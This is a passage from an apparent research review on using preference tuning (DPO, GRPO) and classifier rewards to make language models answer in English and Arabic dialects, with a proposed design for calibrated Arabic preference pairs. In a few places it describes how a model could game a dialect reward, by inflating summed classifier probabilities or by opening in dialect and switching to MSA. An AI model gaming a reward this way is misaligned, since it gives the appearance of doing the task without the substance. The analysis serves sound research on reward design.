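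In Llama and Qwen, the method with the highest reward produced the fewest markers. The counts are small and come mostly from Indian English, but they give no sign that GRPO made the models more dialectal.

Speakers didn't notice an improvement from the extra reward either. Two speakers of each variety compared Llama's answers after GRPO with its answers after SFT alone. Excluding ties, they judged the GRPO answer more dialectal 46% of the time for Australian English, 55% for Indian English and 38% for Northern British English. When they picked the most dialectal answer from DPO, GRPO and GSPO, DPO got the most votes for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO got the most for Australian English. This ranking is weak evidence, and less reliable than the comparison with SFT, because the two Indian English raters picked the same answer in only 12% of trials, below the 33% expected by chance.

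Painter and colleagues blame the feature list. eWAVE records which features exist in a variety, but not how strongly each one makes a text sound local, and many features occur in several varieties. One of the Northern British answers contains the phrase "align with me core values". The possessive *me* is a northern feature, but hardly anyone would use it in a sentence otherwise written in corporate language.

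The formula may be another reason, because it adds up probabilities. For Llama, the average reward corresponds to a sum of about 3.7 after SFT and 3.9 after GRPO, a difference of less than a third of one feature. Suppose the classifier gives each of 30 features a probability of 12%, so that the probabilities add up to 3.6 though no feature is clearly present. If training raises each probability to 13%, the sum rises to 3.9 and the reward increases, even if the text contains no recognizable dialect form. Painter and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but the reward would not prevent it.

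A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model toward any text that scores well, including text unlike anything the classifier learned from. Another classifier in the study was trained on examples of sentiment and sarcasm to tell the varieties apart. When it was applied to answers, a different type of text, it labeled over 80% of the Northern British ones as Australian.

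A language model judge cannot safely replace human raters. Microsoft's Phi-4 rated answers from the model trained for Australian English as more dialectal than those from the broadly trained model in every trial, while Australian raters did so in only 34% of the trials without a tie.

The clearest gains came before training with any reward. In untied trials, raters judged Llama's answers after dialect SFT more dialectal than the ordinary assistant's 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. Markers of Indian English were almost absent before then. SFT failed in the experiment by Kou and colleagues, but their model then went through DPO on Standard English answers, while the preference data here also favored dialect.

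None of this teaches a model to answer in the variety of the request. Painter and colleagues converted the answers but not the requests, so their DPO pairs teach the model to answer Standard English requests in dialect, which the A pairs penalize. Painter and colleagues note that anyone using such models would have to know which variety to use with whom.

### Preference tuning for Arabic dialects

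Robinson and colleagues suggested more balanced post-training data as a cheaper remedy for the MSA default than more balanced pretraining data. *Fanar* (2025), the technical report on the Fanar models, suggests that balance matters at the preference stage. During DPO, the developers found the model defaulting to one language and traced this to unequal numbers of Arabic and English pairs. The report gives no figures for the effect. But if the more frequent language in the pairs can become the default, MSA might too when dialect pairs are rare.

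Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026) used DPO to make models answer in dialect for their AMIYA shared task entry, *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*. They combined summarizing, paraphrasing and story-writing instructions from AL-QASIDA with dialect sentences and had several language models respond. A classifier then identified the variety of each response. If a response was not in the desired dialect, a translation model converted it and the classifier checked it again. Responses in the desired dialect became the preferred answers, and responses in another variety became the rejected ones. With added translation tasks, this produced about 9,600 pairs for Egyptian, Moroccan, Palestinian, Saudi and Syrian Arabic.

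The table shows two models before and after DPO, on about 50 examples per dialect that the researchers had kept out of training. Text overlap is the chrF++ score against a GPT response in the right dialect:

| Model | Dialectness (0–1) | Text overlap (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 0.69 | 32.1 → 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 → 0.42 | 33.4 → 26.5 |

DPO can therefore quickly undo the MSA default in finished assistants. However, the drop in overlap is a bad sign, because the reference answers were in dialect and a good answer should have overlapped with them more after switching from MSA to dialect.

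The competition results confirm the damage. The team's best ADI2 score was 0.629, well above the 0.452 of a team from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, but its best score for translation from dialect into English was only 21.3, compared with 53.4 for MBZUAI. Arabic spelling cannot explain that gap, because the output should be English. In a sample of the output, Gollapalli and colleagues found errors with numbers and names, endlessly repeated characters, and dialect written in Latin letters instead of English. The repetition also occurred in some models without DPO, so preference tuning was not the only cause.

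They conclude that the preferred answer shouldn't be chosen on correct dialect alone. Under that rule, a clumsy Egyptian answer always beats a good MSA one. The method also shares a flaw with the one-sided English pairs. None of the tasks described calls for an answer in MSA or English, so training didn't reward the model for continuing to use them with users who want them.

The share of dialect in the preference data may matter more than the number of pairs. For Gollapalli and colleagues, 9,600 pairs were enough, but they trained only on dialect pairs, went through them three times and tested the models on similar tasks. In English, 20,000 pairs did little for Kou and colleagues, who mixed them with 120,000 ordinary pairs.

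### What Arabic calibrated pairs would need

An Arabic version could keep the three English pair types, but it would need others for the situations in which a dialect speaker expects MSA. For an Egyptian user, the set might look like this:

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Casual question in Egyptian | Egyptian, about as dialectal as the request | MSA |
| The same question in Egyptian | Egyptian, about as dialectal as the request | Exaggerated Egyptian, or Syrian |
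| The same question in MSA | MSA | Egyptian |
| Request in Egyptian for a letter to a landlord | Letter in MSA, comments in Egyptian | Everything in Egyptian |
| Question in Egyptian that asks for an answer in MSA | MSA | Egyptian |

The last row addresses the third failure of the English pairs. A few pairs with requests for English would guard against the failure that Gollapalli and colleagues saw.

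Each request has to come in both MSA and dialect with the same content, and none should reappear in the test set. Many Arabic instruction sets would supply only the MSA half. Some developers also leave dialect out by choice. Liang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models on only the MSA portion of PALM, an Arabic instruction dataset.

**The answers** cost the most to produce. In English, software can replace *isn't* with *ain't* and leave a natural sentence. In Arabic, changing one word of an MSA sentence often produces a mixture that nobody would write, so native speakers should write or at least correct the dialect answers. Doing this for 60,000 pairs would cost too much, so a more realistic plan is to have them write a few thousand and use these to train and check a translation model.

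If every dialect answer is a translation from MSA, DPO may also teach the model to prefer stiff, translated text. To avoid this, writers could compose half of the answers in Egyptian first and then translate them into MSA. The writers should come from more than one region. Eida and colleagues point out that existing Egyptian datasets and tools cover far less southern Egyptian than Cairene, and a team of writers from Cairo would repeat that imbalance.

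The target could be the dialectness of the user's message. If the message scores 0.60 on ALDi, the preferred answer might score between 0.50 and 0.70. This works less well for broad dialect. The scale ends at 1, so an answer to a message at 0.95 can't score much higher than the message, even if its dialect is exaggerated. Speakers would have to judge whether such an answer is exaggerated. Very short messages may not get a reliable score.

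As a control, both training and testing have to include users who write in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The test should also include a second model trained on the same number of extra pairs, but with both answers in MSA. Otherwise, a change might come from the additional training rather than the content of the pairs.

Developers who prefer reinforcement learning could turn the same idea into a reward:

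variety reward = −|dialectness of the reply − dialectness of the request|

For an Egyptian message with a dialect score of 0.80, a reply scoring 0.75 gets a reward of −0.05, and an MSA reply scoring 0.02 gets −0.78. For an MSA message scoring 0.03, the same two replies get −0.72 and −0.01. Unlike the reward in DiaLLM, this one depends on the user's message.

A model could still exploit this reward by opening in dialect and continuing in MSA. GPT-4o's reply of that kind, with a dialectness of 0.64, would receive a fairly good reward of −0.16. Scoring each sentence separately would make this strategy less effective, and adding a country or region score, as in ADI2, would keep the model from answering Egyptian users in Syrian dialect.

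A reward for dialect should require meaning and fluency, so that a model cannot give them up for more dialect. In research on synthetic speech, *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a reward for speaking style that drops to zero once the number of errors in the spoken words passes a limit, to keep the model from learning "expressive gibberish". An Arabic reward could likewise drop to zero when a reply is wrong, incoherent or in the wrong language.

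Software that checks meaning may be unreliable in Arabic. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that a GRPO method for machine translation never improved results for Arabic. The paper attributes this partly to the metric COMET-Kiwi, which was trained mostly on other language families and does not score Arabic word forms reliably. It also cites a strong starting model and unsuitable training text, so it is unclear how much the metric contributed. Native speakers would have to test any such metric on dialect before a developer used it in training. They would also have to read samples during training, since a language model judge can miss a loss of fluency, as happened with Fanar's steered Moroccan replies.

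The SFT checkpoints of *Jais 3* would be a practical starting point, because the smallest has only 0.9 billion parameters and the training data already includes dialect. Researchers could train one copy on calibrated pairs, one on one-sided pairs and one on MSA-only pairs, then compare how the copies answer Egyptian and MSA versions of the same requests. A Swiss German model would probably need SFT on good dialect answers first, because preference tuning is of little use if the model can barely write dialect. Tamil pairs would also have to match the script, so that someone who types colloquial Tamil in Latin letters gets colloquial Tamil back, not literary Tamil in Latin letters.
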